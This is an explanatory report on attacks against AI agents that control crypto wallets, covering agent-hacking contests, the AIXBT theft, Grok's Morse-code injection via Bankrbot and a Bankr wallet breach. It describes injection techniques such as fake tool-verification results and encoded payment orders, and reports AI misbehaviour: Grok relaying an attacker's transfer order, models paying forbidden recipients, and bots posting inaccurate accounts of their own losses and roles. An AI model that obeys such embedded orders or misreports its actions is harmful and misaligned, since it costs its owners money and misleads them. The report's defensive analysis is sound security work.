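The closest successor to Freysa is King Arthur, a bot with its own wallet that the company Stormrae invited people to attack on the Solana network. Players bought credits, and 70% of their spending went to the prize pool. *Stormrae Hosts Record Breaking Solana-Based AI Challenge With 15,000 Participants* (2026), a company press release published by The Defiant in March 2026, announced that 14,959 people had sent 64,526 prompts. Five people succeeded and shared more than $28,000.

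That is one success in about 12,900 prompts, or 0.008%. Freysa's rate, one in 482, was about 27 times higher. But 0.008% lies inside the interval for Freysa, so we can't conclude from these two contests alone that the newer bot was stronger. Stormrae's announcement also omits the model and the bot's instructions.

Other contests offer prizes but let people attack for free. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one that began in March 2025, less than four months after Freysa's defeat, and offered $171,800 in prizes and immediate feedback on each attempt. Gray Swan, the organiser, reports that participants broke every model many times. They succeeded against the most robust, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 1.47% of chats. Participants attacked many kinds of agent, so this figure does not measure how often attacks on wallet agents succeed.

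A contest about payments ran from March to August 2026. Participants tried to get a simulated bank's AI agent to transfer money, at five levels of difficulty, for up to $5,000. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports that 74.6% of attempts at the first level produced a transfer, while none of the 879 attempts at the top level did. Neither result reveals much about the model's resistance, because the first level allowed payments to anyone and ordinary code blocked every payment at the top level, whatever the model decided.

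A later and more informative experiment, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), replayed the contest's 4,371 attacks on 14 current models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. At the three middle levels, where the agent could pay some recipients but not others, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs (0.18%), and five models never did. With a check in ordinary code between the model and the payment tool, there were no such payments in 69,297 runs. Uchibeke's company sells that check, but has released the data for others to examine. Replays also make the models look somewhat safer than they are, because the attackers wrote for a different system and could not adjust their messages to the new models' answers.

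A trick similar to the one that beat Freysa caused 112 of the 140 forbidden payments. In 103 of the attacks, the participant's message included a fake result from the tool that verifies recipients, as if it had already approved the payee. When these attacks worked, it was almost always because the researcher had replayed the whole conversation, and they succeeded in 7.7% of those runs. Like p0pular.eth, these participants gave the model false information about whether a payment would break the rule, rather than trying to change the rule. Seven of the 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, made a forbidden payment in response to these attacks at least once. The Claude and Gemini models and GPT-6 Astra never did.

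## AIXBT: a theft first taken for a tricked bot

On 18 March 2025, less than four months after Freysa's first defeat, a bot named AIXBT sent 55.5 ETH, worth about $105,000, to a stranger on X. Many people assumed the stranger had talked it into paying. According to the Chinese-language crypto news site BlockTempo, a researcher who posts as S4mmy thought AIXBT had ended up in Freysa's game by accident. Within a day, the bot's operator said somebody had broken into its control panel and nobody had manipulated the model.

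### A market commentator with a wallet

AIXBT comments on cryptocurrency markets in the character of a purple frog. *Analyzing the performance, technical features and potential value accumulation path* (Khemani, 2025) reports that it started in late 2024 on Virtuals Protocol, a platform for creating AI agents with their own tokens, and had over 300,000 followers by mid-January 2025. Traders who held 600,000 AIXBT tokens, then worth over $200,000, could use a separate market analysis tool.

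Khemani tried to work out how much of the account was automatic. AIXBT answered more than 2,000 messages a day, and a public log showed each reply as the software composed it. Khemani was 99% certain that nobody wrote or approved the replies. One clue was a wrong answer about English football that would have been right a year earlier, a typical mistake for a model without current information. AIXBT also posted market news about ten minutes past every hour. Those posts had no log, and Khemani thought a person might be writing them.

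The wallet ran on Simulacrum, a product that the software company Empyreal released around the end of November 2024. FSInsight's *Empyreal* (2024), an investment research note, explains how Simulacrum turns posts into transfers. Every social media profile also serves as a wallet, and its owner never has to handle a private key. To pay someone, the owner posts a command in plain text, such as an order to tip another user. Three AI validators check whether the post appeared, but not whether the owner wanted to send the money. If two of them confirm the post, the system carries out the transfer on Base.

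Three months before the theft, FSInsight listed this design as a risk because anyone who got into a profile could spend its funds. It was still optimistic about Empyreal's token.

AIXBT's followers could watch it use Simulacrum, and anyone could track its wallet on Simulacrum's public explorer. Empyreal's own bot, Simmi, tipped it $1,000. People on X then prompted AIXBT to create a token, and it launched one called CHAOS, whose quoted value briefly passed $35 million. CHAOS and Simmi's token together earned over $600,000 in trading fees in about two weeks, half of which went to Empyreal. The stolen ETH may have come from AIXBT's share, although the reports of the theft don't trace it.

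### The tip and the fall in the token

The operator, a pseudonymous developer called 0rxbt, said the attack happened at 2 a.m. UTC. Two malicious replies entered AIXBT's queue of outgoing posts. Simulacrum then sent a 55.5 ETH tip to an X user called Fungus Man.

The payment is on the public ledger, as Collymore (2025) reported that day in *aixbt agent reportedly tricked into sending 55.50 ETH to now-deleted-account*. Fungus Man's account and its exchange with AIXBT have disappeared, so all that remains of the conversation is a post by Simulacrum's account and other people's screenshots. Some reports say the recipient's account was deleted, and others say it was suspended. Both may be right, because BlockTempo reports that after the original account closed, another user took over its name hoping for easy money, and X later froze that account too.

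The number of payments is also unclear. Poddar (2025), in *AiXBT token slides 6% after AI influencer suffers hack*, describes two transactions, one for each malicious reply. Collymore describes a single transfer of the full 55.5 ETH. If Collymore is right, nobody has explained what the other reply did.

Estimates of the loss range from about $100,000 to $106,200, depending on the ETH price each report used. ETH trades in very large volumes, so the thief could have sold it for close to the quoted value, unlike the memecoins in other cases.

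The AIXBT token fell as the news spread. Reported drops range from 6% to 21%, though the reported prices after the fall are nearly the same. The last column below shows the starting price each pair of figures implies.

| Source | Price after the fall | Reported fall | Implied starting price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar | $0.096 | 6.2% | $0.103 |
| AIXBT's own post, via BlockTempo | $0.098 | 16.4% | $0.117 |
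| The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) | $0.094 | over 21% | $0.119 |

So the disagreement is mostly about when to start measuring. Poddar puts the total quoted value of the remaining tokens at $82.5 million, so the fall erased between $5 million and $21 million of quoted value. Even the lower figure is about 50 times the theft. The theft can't account for the whole fall, since tokens linked to AI agents had been falling since January and Virtuals Protocol's token had lost 47% in the previous month. Still, holders of AIXBT's token probably lost far more on paper than was stolen from the wallet.

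### Baited or broken into

In both explanations, AIXBT's account posted an order to tip Fungus Man, and Simulacrum carried out the order. The explanations differ on how the order got into the queue.

The bot's account posted that it had "got baited into sending 55.50 eth to anon", and an X user's screenshot identified the recipient as Fungus Man. In this version of events, Fungus Man wrote something to AIXBT and the model answered with a tip. This was a reasonable first guess, because the bot replied to strangers all day and strangers had already prompted it into launching a token. But none of the reports quotes a message from Fungus Man that could have persuaded the model, and nobody seems to have published that night's reply log.

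According to 0rxbt, an intruder got into a secure dashboard and queued the two replies there. Collymore quotes 0rxbt as saying the theft was not "a result of our AI agent getting tricked". The team moved to new servers, changed its keys, paused access to the dashboard and gave the thief's address to cryptocurrency exchanges. These steps make sense after a break-in, but a careful team might also take them before it knew what had happened. 0rxbt published no access records and did not explain how the intruder got in.

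An operator whose bot has lost money has a motive to blame a break-in. New keys and servers can fix a break-in, but a model that was tricked into sending money may be tricked again, and the value of AIXBT's token depended on people thinking the bot was clever. However, 0rxbt could check the server's records, which outside observers could not see. The statement also gave a time and a number of replies, which the team's own records could later have contradicted.

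The transfer would look the same on the ledger whether or not the bot was baited, but earlier transactions could provide indirect evidence. Someone who discovers that a bot pays on request will often try a small amount first, so a run of unexplained small tips before 18 March would support the baiting version. None of the reports mentions such tips or anyone looking for them.

Several accounts blend the two explanations. 0rxbt wrote of malicious "replies", which suggests finished posts that the model had no part in writing. A Cryptonews article that appears in Digital Money Box's *Hacker Exploits AI Crypto Bot AIXBT, Steals 55 ETH* changed this to fraudulent "prompts", which would mean that the intruder gave the model instructions and it followed them. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, based only on that article, repeats the change, although it calls the whole event alleged. The AI-written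 summary in OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* also combines a dashboard breach with malicious prompts. If the intruder did use prompts, the model had some part in the theft, but its mistake would be much easier to excuse, because the text came through a channel that only the operator was supposed to control.

The Block left both possibilities open and noted that there was no detailed technical breakdown. It seems that no one has since published one, named the thief or reported recovering any money. Most later writers have chosen one explanation without new evidence. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) calls the theft a "command injection attack" and cites a single post on Binance Square, a crypto exchange's social network. In computer security, command injection ordinarily means getting a computer to run an attacker's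 commands, so the term fits a break-in at least as well as a tricked model.

PointGuard AI's *AI Trading Bot Manipulated Into Six-Figure Loss* goes further and states that nobody compromised any infrastructure. It says attackers gradually conditioned the bot to treat transfers as normal, but offers no evidence for this. It also does not mention 0rxbt's statement and gives the wrong date for the theft. PointGuard AI sells software for monitoring the behaviour of AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in this account.

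A break-in is somewhat more likely than baiting to explain the theft. The account of a break-in comes from the only person known to have had access to the records, while the main direct evidence for baiting is the bot's posts about itself.

### The bot's own account

AIXBT's posts about the theft were wrong or inconsistent on several points. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* notes that the bot seemed to put the loss at 30 ETH, when the ledger showed 55.5. After 0rxbt blamed the dashboard, the bot stopped mentioning bait and told followers to expect better security once the servers had moved. Later, when people jokingly asked it for more tips, it refused and called the theft a security incident. It also said its token's quoted value had peaked at $313 million, but Khemani had put the value at over $400 million in January, and Poddar gives a peak of $755 million.

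This is to be expected from the way such a bot works. After the theft, the model's context window could have included the tip and a stream of replies from people who were sure that someone had scammed the bot. Unless the operator had connected the model to the server's access records, it could not distinguish a reply it had generated from one an intruder had inserted under its name. "Got baited" may simply have been the most natural thing to write after so many replies saying the same. The later version followed 0rxbt's statement just as closely, so it isn't evidence of a break-in either.

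The model also may not have written the post, and readers had no way to tell. If Khemani was right that a person could be behind some of AIXBT's posts, a team member might have typed the line about being baited. The line would then be much stronger evidence, because it would be an early admission by someone with access to the system.

The bot's wording also caused confusion. It wrote that its "simu wallet was cooked", which The Block took to mean a simulation wallet for building model portfolios. The OECD's summary repeats the phrase. A wallet for simulated trading would not need to hold real ETH, and "simu" is almost certainly short for Simulacrum.

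A record that the bot could not alter would have been more useful than anything it posted. For each reply, the record would contain the text the model received, the text it produced, and the name of anyone who added or edited a post by hand. AIXBT's public log already covered part of this. Two months before the theft, Khemani had suggested adding a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program produced an output, to reassure followers that nobody was tampering with the bot's posts. The certificate, or its absence, would also have shown whether the model wrote the order to tip Fungus Man.

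### Posting as a way to spend

If 0rxbt is right, the intruder bypassed the model, so a better model would not have prevented the theft. The attack success rates that laboratories publish don't cover this kind of break-in, because they measure how models respond to hostile text. A break-in takes more skill than a reply on X, but the thief doesn't have to get past the model's refusals, and $105,000 is enough to pay for days of work. Ordinary hackers can also learn about the funded wallet behind a bot's account from the same publicity that brings it thousands of hopeful messages.

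Simulacrum made the hacker's job easier because an intruder could give the wallet orders by making the account post a sentence, without needing the private key. The two-of-three vote among validators didn't stop the theft, since AIXBT's account really had posted the order. A hijacked X account leaves an ordinary company with embarrassing posts or links to a scam, but a bot whose wallet takes orders from its posts, as Bankr's wallets also do, loses whatever the wallet will pay out.

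That puts a lot of trust in software that people don't usually protect like a bank account. A bot may depend on the account's password, a scheduling tool, the team's dashboard and the server that stores the queue. Anyone who controls one of these may be able to spend the money. Such break-ins are not unusual in the crypto business. Collymore mentions a recent one in which hackers took over the social media accounts of another company, Kaito AI.

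AIXBT's operator had one safeguard that worked. 0rxbt said that the Simulacrum wallet was separate from the bot's core systems and that the loss would not affect development, so the intruder evidently could not reach the project's other funds through the posting queue. But nothing stopped a single tip of 55.5 ETH from leaving that wallet, more than 100 times the $1,000 that Simmi had once sent to AIXBT.

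The bot's post about being baited also called the loss a lesson about "automating high value [transactions]". That lesson holds whichever explanation is true, because a person who had to approve large payments outside the dashboard could have stopped this one. Protos questioned how the account could remove automation and remain an AI agent, but AIXBT could have kept answering 2,000 messages a day by itself and waited for approval only before sending more than, say, $100.

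## Grok and Bankr: transfers ordered through public replies

After the AIXBT theft, the bot's operator could at least check the server records, change the keys and tell the public what had happened. Grok's wallet had no operator to do this. Bankr's software had created it automatically, and no one at xAI, the company that makes Grok, managed it. Strangers got Grok to order payments from it in March 2025 and again on 4 May 2026. Two weeks after the May theft, somebody took money from 14 other Bankr wallets, and security companies disagree about how.

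### How a chatbot came to own a wallet

Privy supplies Bankr's wallets. According to the company's *From Terminal to Timeline* (2025), its servers create a wallet for an X account as soon as the account interacts with Bankrbot, and let the bot make transactions from that wallet.

According to BlockTempo, users can then post instructions in ordinary language telling the bot to buy or sell a token, place an order that executes when the token reaches a certain price, launch a new token, or send money to an address or another X account. They can also log in to Bankr's website with their X account and give the same orders in private.

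*Grok's Million Dollar Moment is Loading*, by the pseudonymous crypto writer mleejr, dates the release of Grok's account to the evening of 6 March 2025. By the next morning, a stranger had drawn the account into an exchange with Bankrbot, and Grok had a wallet.

It is not entirely clear who held the wallet's keys. Bankr later said that it didn't, and that nobody at xAI administered the wallet. The security company SlowMist disagrees. In its analysis, summarised in BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*, it calls the wallet custodial, meaning that a company keeps the keys for the user. Privy's description suggests that the company was Privy. In any case, Bankr decided which posts counted as orders, so it could also ignore them.

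xAI's staff could presumably have logged in with Grok's X account and moved the money somewhere safer. In spring 2025 mleejr pointed out that the X login was the wallet's only protection and asked whether xAI would secure it. The wallet still held billions of tokens a year later.

### The launch of DRB

On 7 March 2025, an X user called domin asked Grok to suggest a name for a token that Bankrbot could launch. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot (DRB), and Bankrbot created the token.

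Later accounts exaggerated Grok's role in creating the DRB token. BlockTempo reports that domin had told Bankrbot to go ahead once Grok answered, so a person gave the order and Grok only chose the name. ForkLog quotes Grok's explanation at the time, which was that the name was short, memorable and suited to a financial bot. Within days, Grok was posting that it had created DRB without human intervention. By the end of the month, Privy was writing that Grok had launched the token to raise money for relief of the US national debt.

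The launch also needed help from an outsider. Bankr let people create tokens only if their wallet held 5 million of Bankr's own tokens, and Grok's did not. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) reports that somebody in Bankr's community sent them to Grok's wallet. BlockTempo estimated they were worth about $1,600. Anyone can send tokens to an address without permission, so a stranger could change what Grok's wallet was allowed to do. Bankr later dropped the requirement but went on to tie other permissions to a token that anyone could give away.

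DRB was a memecoin whose main attraction was its link with Grok. According to *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025), its quoted value reached $38 million within three days. It then fell back. Trading also earned money for Grok's wallet, which was the token's official creator. Bankrbot launches tokens through a program called Clanker, which puts the whole supply into a trading pool that charges 1% on each trade. The creator receives 40% of that charge, according to BlockTempo, or $4 for every $1,000 traded. A week after the launch, people were trading $25 million of DRB a day, so the wallet was earning about $100,000 a day.

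### The theft of March 2025

The first theft happened before most of that money arrived. Bankr's founder, who goes by Deployer, described it on X the same day. Clanker's fees don't reach the creator's wallet until someone claims them, and anyone can do so on the creator's behalf. Someone claimed Grok's fees, which moved them into its Bankr wallet, and then someone tricked Grok into sending them elsewhere. It isn't clear whether the same person did both, but one person could have, since neither step required access to anything private.

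Peaster puts the loss at about 4 ETH, or roughly $8,000 at that month's prices. Grok ordered the payment about six and a half hours after Bankrbot launched DRB. A little over three hours later, Deployer announced that Bankrbot would no longer respond to Grok. These intervals come from the X post numbers in Peaster's links, which encode the time of posting.

Strangers had meanwhile used the two bots to launch 16 more tokens, hoping for another DRB. Grok had not been built to have a wallet, and Deployer told The Block that it "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet and safeguard its funds".

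A later report gives the loss as $330,000, which is almost certainly wrong. ForkLog cites Deployer as saying that Grok earned $270,000 in its first three days, so the wallet can hardly have lost $330,000 on the first afternoon. The figure may be a later balance mistaken for the loss, since the reported total passed $330,000 a few days after the theft.

### Publicity for a wallet that had just been robbed

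Grok's wallet kept collecting fees after Bankr decided to stop acting on Grok's orders. On 10 March, three days after the theft, the Base network's account on X announced that "Grok's AI-controlled wallet" had collected more than $200,000 in fees. *Grok has a wallet now* (onchaindaily, 2025), from a newsletter with over 35,000 subscribers, repeated the announcement almost word for word but gave the sum as more than $500,000. Neither mentioned that a stranger had already tricked Grok into giving money away. The wallet was also no longer under an AI's control in any useful sense, because Bankrbot was ignoring Grok.

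Announcements like these attract thieves, but xAI, whose bot they described, did not make them. An operator that announces its own bot can decide whether the publicity is worth the risk. xAI had not asked for the wallet, and the people who publicised it had no duty to protect it. Base, Bankr and everyone who held DRB gained from the attention.

By 14 March, the wallet had collected more than $600,000 in fees since the theft, and mleejr wrote at the end of the month that the total was approaching $1 million. The pool pays fees in both currencies traded there, so about half came in a form of ETH that is easy to sell and the rest in DRB, counted at its quoted price. By then Grok held about 1.2% of all DRB. Deployer suggested using the earnings to buy tokens and destroy them, which would have pleased DRB's holders, but the wallet evidently kept at least a large part of its DRB.

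### The transfer of 4 May 2026

Fourteen months later, an attacker used a message in Morse code to steal much of that stock. The theft depended on both Grok and Bankrbot working normally.

The preparation involved a Bankr Club Membership token, a non-fungible (unique) token, or NFT, that served as a membership card. Bankr had planned a club of 1,000 for its heaviest users, and holding the token gave a wallet wider powers. According to MEXC, a crypto exchange that republishes news, Grok's wallet had only a limited ability to make transfers without it. That limit must have been newer, because Grok had sent away its 4 ETH before the club opened.

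Reports differ on how the membership token reached the wallet. BeInCrypto and MEXC say the attacker sent it as a gift, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says the attacker "reportedly" did so. CryptoSlate says only that the attacker identified the token in the wallet before the theft. These accounts may be compatible, since an attacker who had sent the token would also have checked that it had arrived. The ledger records the sender of every token, so anyone could check, but none of the reports cites the transfer.

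This question matters more for the design of such wallets than for Grok's wallet in particular. If a membership card widens a wallet's powers and anyone can send it one, the owner doesn't control those powers. That would matter little to a human user, because only they can give the wallet orders. But when the user is a bot that writes posts on request, anyone who can get it to write the right sentence can use each new power too.

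The attacker then needed a payment order from Grok's account, because Bankrbot would have looked for the money in the attacker's own wallet if the attacker had tagged it directly. So the attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code and asked for a translation. CryptoSlate reports that the message also had distracting formatting and perhaps programming tricks, but its reporters could not check this because the attacker had deleted the message. Crowdfund Insider's *DeFi and Crypto Ecosystem Faces Considerable Threats from Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* (2026) instead describes the message as commands hidden in a question about code.

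The Morse code probably helped by making a suspicious request to post a payment order look like a translation puzzle. It would also have hidden the order from a filter that searches incoming posts for payment words.

Grok replied publicly with the decoded text, which tagged Bankrbot with an instruction to send 3 billion DRB to an address. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the owner of Grok's wallet, made the transfer on Base, and posted a confirmation.

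### What the tokens were worth

Reports agree on the amount, 3 billion DRB, which is recorded on the ledger, but differ on its dollar value. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000, SlowMist gives $174,570, and Crowdfund Insider gives about $204,000. These figures are all based on quoted prices and imply between $50 and $68 per million tokens. The price of an obscure memecoin can easily move that much in a day.

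The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and deleted the X account within minutes of the transfer. None of the reports gives the amount raised by the sale, which was probably less than the quoted value.

The attacker returned most of the money, in ETH and USDC rather than DRB. Deployer put the returned share at 80% and said Bankr would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community. BitcoinWorld reports a share of 80% to 88%. By SlowMist's valuation, the attacker kept between $21,000 and $35,000. The actual amount may be lower, because nobody has said whether the percentages refer to the quoted value of the tokens or to the proceeds of the sale.

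BitcoinWorld reports that the two sides negotiated and treated the remainder as an unofficial bug bounty, a reward companies pay to people who report security holes. A group called the DRB Task Force rejected this and called the case plain theft. It said the attacker had offered to return the 80% only after community members had found out the attacker's personal details.

The Task Force has the better argument. Bounty hunters normally report a vulnerability before they use it, or at least keep the money ready to return, but this attacker sold the tokens and tried to disappear. Still, the description suited both sides because the attacker could keep some money without admitting a crime, and Bankr could report a large recovery within days.

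It was also unclear who was entitled to the money. The tokens had been in Grok's wallet, but Bankr was negotiating over them and planned to settle the rest with other holders of the token, DRB. Those holders had an interest because a sudden sale of 3 billion tokens lowers DRB's price. The AI Incident Database lists them among the parties harmed.

### The block that disappeared

Bankr had stopped acting on Grok's replies in March 2025, so these transfers should not have been possible. Deployer explained that the old version of Bankr's agent had a rule in its code to ignore Grok's replies, so that nobody could use one language model to inject instructions into another. Bankr later rewrote the agent without that rule.

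Programmers often lose old fixes this way. A developer hurriedly adds a line after something goes wrong, and a year later someone rebuilding the program from a list of its features doesn't know why the line was there. The usual protection is an automated test that repeats the old attack and fails if the attack succeeds. Bankr hasn't said whether it had such a test.

Attackers had good reason to remember the earlier theft, because Deployer and several news sites had described it and the wallet by then held far more money. A thief only had to find out whether Bankrbot was acting on Grok's replies again, and anyone could test this by getting Grok to tag it with a harmless request.

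A theft of 4 ETH in March 2025 used the same two bots and the same wallet as the theft of May 2026. This contradicts Crowdfund Insider's claim that the later theft was the first documented case in which a prompt injection drained money from a live wallet. The earlier theft was much smaller, which may be why people forgot it.

After the second theft, Bankr put a stronger block on Grok's account. It also offered users optional restrictions, including a switch that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies on X. These restrictions help only if the wallet's owner turns them on, and no owner was watching Grok's wallet.

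### When one bot's words become another's order

Bankrbot could confirm that the payment order came from Grok's account, but not that anyone at xAI wanted the payment. Simulacrum had the same weakness when it paid out AIXBT's money.

The user who prompts Grok partly determines what it posts, and the attacker wrote almost all of the payment order. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an outsider gets it to use authority that the outsider lacks. Here, that authority was the power to command a wallet.

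Grok may not have had any information about this authority. Bankr had created the wallet without any change to Grok's software, and xAI had no need to tell the model about it. If Grok's instructions did not mention the wallet, a payment order to Bankrbot would have looked much like any other sentence in a translation exercise.

This makes it doubtful that a more robust model would have been enough. Grok's own instructions were to help the people who wrote to it, so it could translate the message without breaking any rule. Injection benchmarks typically count an attack as successful when the agent misuses one of its own tools, but Grok made no payment through a tool and only posted a sentence. A model could therefore score nearly perfectly on such a benchmark and still have translated the message.

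With stricter checks, Grok might have recognized the decoded text as a payment order addressed to a payment bot. CryptoSlate recommends that bots check encoded text before publishing a translation, and that they check replies that look like commands. These checks would stop some attacks, but xAI would have to know which accounts on X treat posts as orders and what form those orders take. Any developer can start another such service without telling xAI, and Bankrbot accepts ordinary English, so there is no fixed format to search for.

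Bankr was in a much better position than Grok to prevent the theft, because it had the details of the wallet, recipient and amount before it moved the money. BitcoinWorld reports that SlowMist also mainly blamed Bankr, for turning Grok's words directly into a transfer without checking who wanted it. SlowMist also criticised how a membership feature could switch on high-risk permissions.

Bankr's design can be defended. The service is popular because it requires only a post, and the rule that whoever controls the account controls the wallet is easy to understand. If a swindler persuades a human user to post a payment order, Bankrbot will carry out that order too, and most people would blame the swindler. On this view, the owner of an account is responsible for what it posts.

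That argument works for people who chose to use Bankr. It is much weaker for xAI, which got a wallet because strangers had made its chatbot mention another company's bot. Bankr could have required each account's owner to log in once and confirm that public posts could spend money. Grok's wallet would still have collected fees, but no stranger could have spent them. Each new user would have had to complete one extra step, in a product whose selling point was the lack of such steps.

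Blocking Grok by name protects only the wallet that thieves had already robbed twice. Other chatbots also answer strangers on X, and any of them could receive a wallet in the same way. Bankr could keep a list of chatbot accounts, but it would always be incomplete because many people run chatbots from accounts that look like a person's.

Checking the payment itself avoids the problem of identifying bots. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon, distinguishes rules that a program can verify, such as "never send money to account 183509", from rules that need interpretation, such as "never send money to people I don't like". Deciding whether xAI wanted to send 3 billion DRB to a stranger took interpretation, and Bankrbot got it wrong. A program could have verified whether the recipient was on an approved list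 and the amount was below a cap.

Hua and colleagues built a payment rule of that form, with a list of approved merchants and a limit for each payment. They use it after a payment to decide whether an agent's provider owes its user compensation, but the same check can run before a transfer. The result is the same whether the order came in English, in Morse code or through a chain of three chatbots.

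The list of approved recipients for Grok's wallet would have been easy to write. It could have been empty, because xAI didn't use the wallet to pay anybody. A list would be much more annoying for an ordinary user who sends tokens to new people every week, and Bankr could not have imposed an empty one on everybody. But it could have imposed an empty list on every wallet whose owner had never logged in.

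### The fourteen wallets

On 19 May 2026, fifteen days after the Morse code theft, Bankr stopped all transactions because users had reported missing money. It soon confirmed that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets and promised to repay the owners in full. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* describes a user who asked the Bankr agent for their balance and learned that their holdings of two tokens on Base were already at zero.

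Estimates of the total loss differ by a factor of three. *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* reports that the attacker took a total of about $150,000 from 14 wallets. It also cites SlowMist as reporting that three addresses linked to the attacker held about $440,000. SlowMist's database of crypto thefts lists $440,000 as the amount lost.

The balances of a thief's addresses do not reliably show what a particular group of victims lost, because they may include money from other thefts and they exclude anything the thief has already moved. Cointelegraph gives $150,000 as the most that any single wallet lost, which would reconcile the figures. Bankr must know what it agreed to repay, but it does not seem to have published a total.

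The cause matters more to other users, but it is less certain. SlowMist's founder, Yu Xian, blamed the trust between Grok and Bankrbot, which he said let an attacker get transactions signed without permission. SlowMist's database classes the theft as social engineering, meaning manipulation rather than a break-in, and mentions prompt injection and Morse code. Halborn, another security company, said the fault might lie in the wallets' keys or in users' login sessions. A thief who copies a session, the temporary credential that keeps someone logged in, can give orders as that user without the password.

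SlowMist had analysed the theft of 4 May and traced the attacker's addresses in this one, so it may have had evidence that it didn't publish. But its summary doesn't explain how the attacker could have used Grok to take money from these 14 wallets. An order from Grok's account spends money from Grok's wallet, and the 14 wallets belonged to other users. The attacker would have needed another trick, such as a way to make Bankrbot treat Grok's words as an order from somebody else. The attacker would also have had to get past the new block on Grok, which was at most two weeks old.

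Bankr's advice to the victims fits Halborn's suggestion better. Bankr told them to abandon their wallets, cancel any standing permissions to spend, create new wallets on a clean device and scan their computers for malicious software. It also warned that the attacker might already have their seed phrases, the lists of words from which anyone can reconstruct a wallet's private key. Persuading a bot to make a payment doesn't reveal a seed phrase. If Bankr had been sure that the attacker had only manipulated its agent, changing the agent would have been enough.

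However, the advice isn't proof, because a company that doesn't yet know what happened will sensibly tell its users to prepare for the worst. Some of the wording may also come from a standard checklist. Privy had advertised that users of its wallets never have to deal with seed phrases, so the warning doesn't fit Bankr's product well.

A fault in keys or sessions is the simpler explanation for a theft from 14 unrelated users, but little evidence for it has been published. SlowMist's entry mentions Morse code, which matches the earlier theft so closely that the entry may have combined the two. Bankr said it was investigating but does not seem to have released a final account of the cause.

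The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. Turning off orders from public replies would protect users if the attacker manipulated the bots, but not if the attacker had keys or sessions. In that case, users who had only ever given orders in private were in as much danger as those who posted them on X. How the theft is classified also affects how dangerous prompt injection appears. Adding SlowMist's $440,000 to the $174,570 from Grok's wallet would more than triple the total attributed to manipulation of Bankr in May 2026, although nobody has publicly demonstrated that manipulation caused the larger loss.

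## Lobstar Wilde: a begging reply and an accidental transfer

On 22 February 2026, Lobstar Wilde gave away 52.4 million tokens after a stranger asked it for 4 SOL (the Solana network's currency), worth about $310. The bot had lost track of what it owned. Its operator, Nik Pash, published a detailed explanation on Substack the next day. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* says that the loss was neither an exploit nor a prompt injection. Bankr, by contrast, never published a cause for the theft from the 14 wallets.

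### A trading bot that paid beggars

Pash had been running the agent for a few weeks on OpenClaw, the software Fiu also used. At first it had no money and could talk only to him. He then got bored and gave it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, an X account, access to trading protocols, and tools for searching the web, analysing images and downloading books.

Pash's announcement on X, quoted by HODL FM (2026), mentioned the $50,000 and added, "Told him make no mistakes." The public goal was to reach $1 million. On Substack, Pash recalled telling the bot to be itself and have fun. The difference affects how one judges what followed, because giving money to strangers is a mistake for a trader but not obviously one for a bot told to have fun. SolanaFloor describes a later post in which Pash advised developers to shape an agent's personality and motivations instead of telling it what not to do.

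The bot had thousands of followers within hours. It posted about the books it was reading, including Georges Bataille's *The Accursed Share*, which is about the need to squander excess wealth. According to Pash, it then made a habit of picking someone who was begging in its replies, buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the LOBSTAR memecoin, sending them the tokens, and quoting their post with an aloof remark.

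### Unsolicited tokens

Strangers created LOBSTAR without asking Pash. Its trading pool opened on 20 February, the day he announced the wallet, according to DexPaprika's *Lobstar/SOL Pool*. The strangers named the bot's wallet as the recipient of the creator's trading fees and sent it 5% of the supply. As with Grok and DRB, neither step required the operator's consent.

The gift was worth about $11,000 at that day's lowest price, and two days later its quoted value was at least $250,000. Pash had decided to risk $50,000 in public, but most of the wallet's quoted value was now in a token he hadn't chosen.

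The fees came from Pump.fun, a service for launching and trading memecoins, which passes part of its charge on each trade to the creator's wallet. According to Doji, in *Transaction Fees on Pump.fun*, that part is as much as 0.95% of the trade for a small token and falls in steps to 0.05% once the token's whole supply is worth 98,000 SOL. In late February 2026, that was about $7.8 million. (Blockworks' *Pump.fun adopts dynamic fee model as market share surges past Bonk* gives the threshold as $20 million, presumably because SOL was worth more at the time.)

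Pash called the bot's habit a "self-sustaining machine". Gifts made for entertaining posts, the posts encouraged people to trade LOBSTAR, and the trading paid fees into the wallet. The bot's own purchases added very little, since buying $300 of tokens earned the wallet between 15 cents and $2.85, depending on the fee rate. Other people had to trade between about $32,000 and $600,000 of LOBSTAR to recover one gift, so the gifts paid for themselves only while many people were trading.

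### What happened on 22 February

That morning, Pash noticed that the bot had done nothing for more than six hours. When he wrote to it on Telegram, he got an error message about a tool name longer than 200 characters.

OpenClaw gives an agent three kinds of memory. The first is the current conversation, including every message and tool call, in the model's context window. The second is a set of files on disk that describe the agent's character and tools and hold its long-term notes. OpenClaw inserts these files at the start of every session. The third is an index for searching them.

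When a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw has the model summarise the older part. Just before that, it prompts the agent to save anything important to the files. This step should preserve facts such as a wallet's balance, but here it never ran. The conversation contained a tool call with an overlong name, and the model's provider rejected any request that included it. Summarising the conversation required such a request, so it failed too.

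Pash had to start a new session. The bot still had its files, so its personality and tools were intact, but it had never written down that it owned 52 million LOBSTAR. Pash told it to catch up by reading the old conversations. From these it learned that it had been paying beggars, and it started doing so again, but it did not learn how many tokens it already had.

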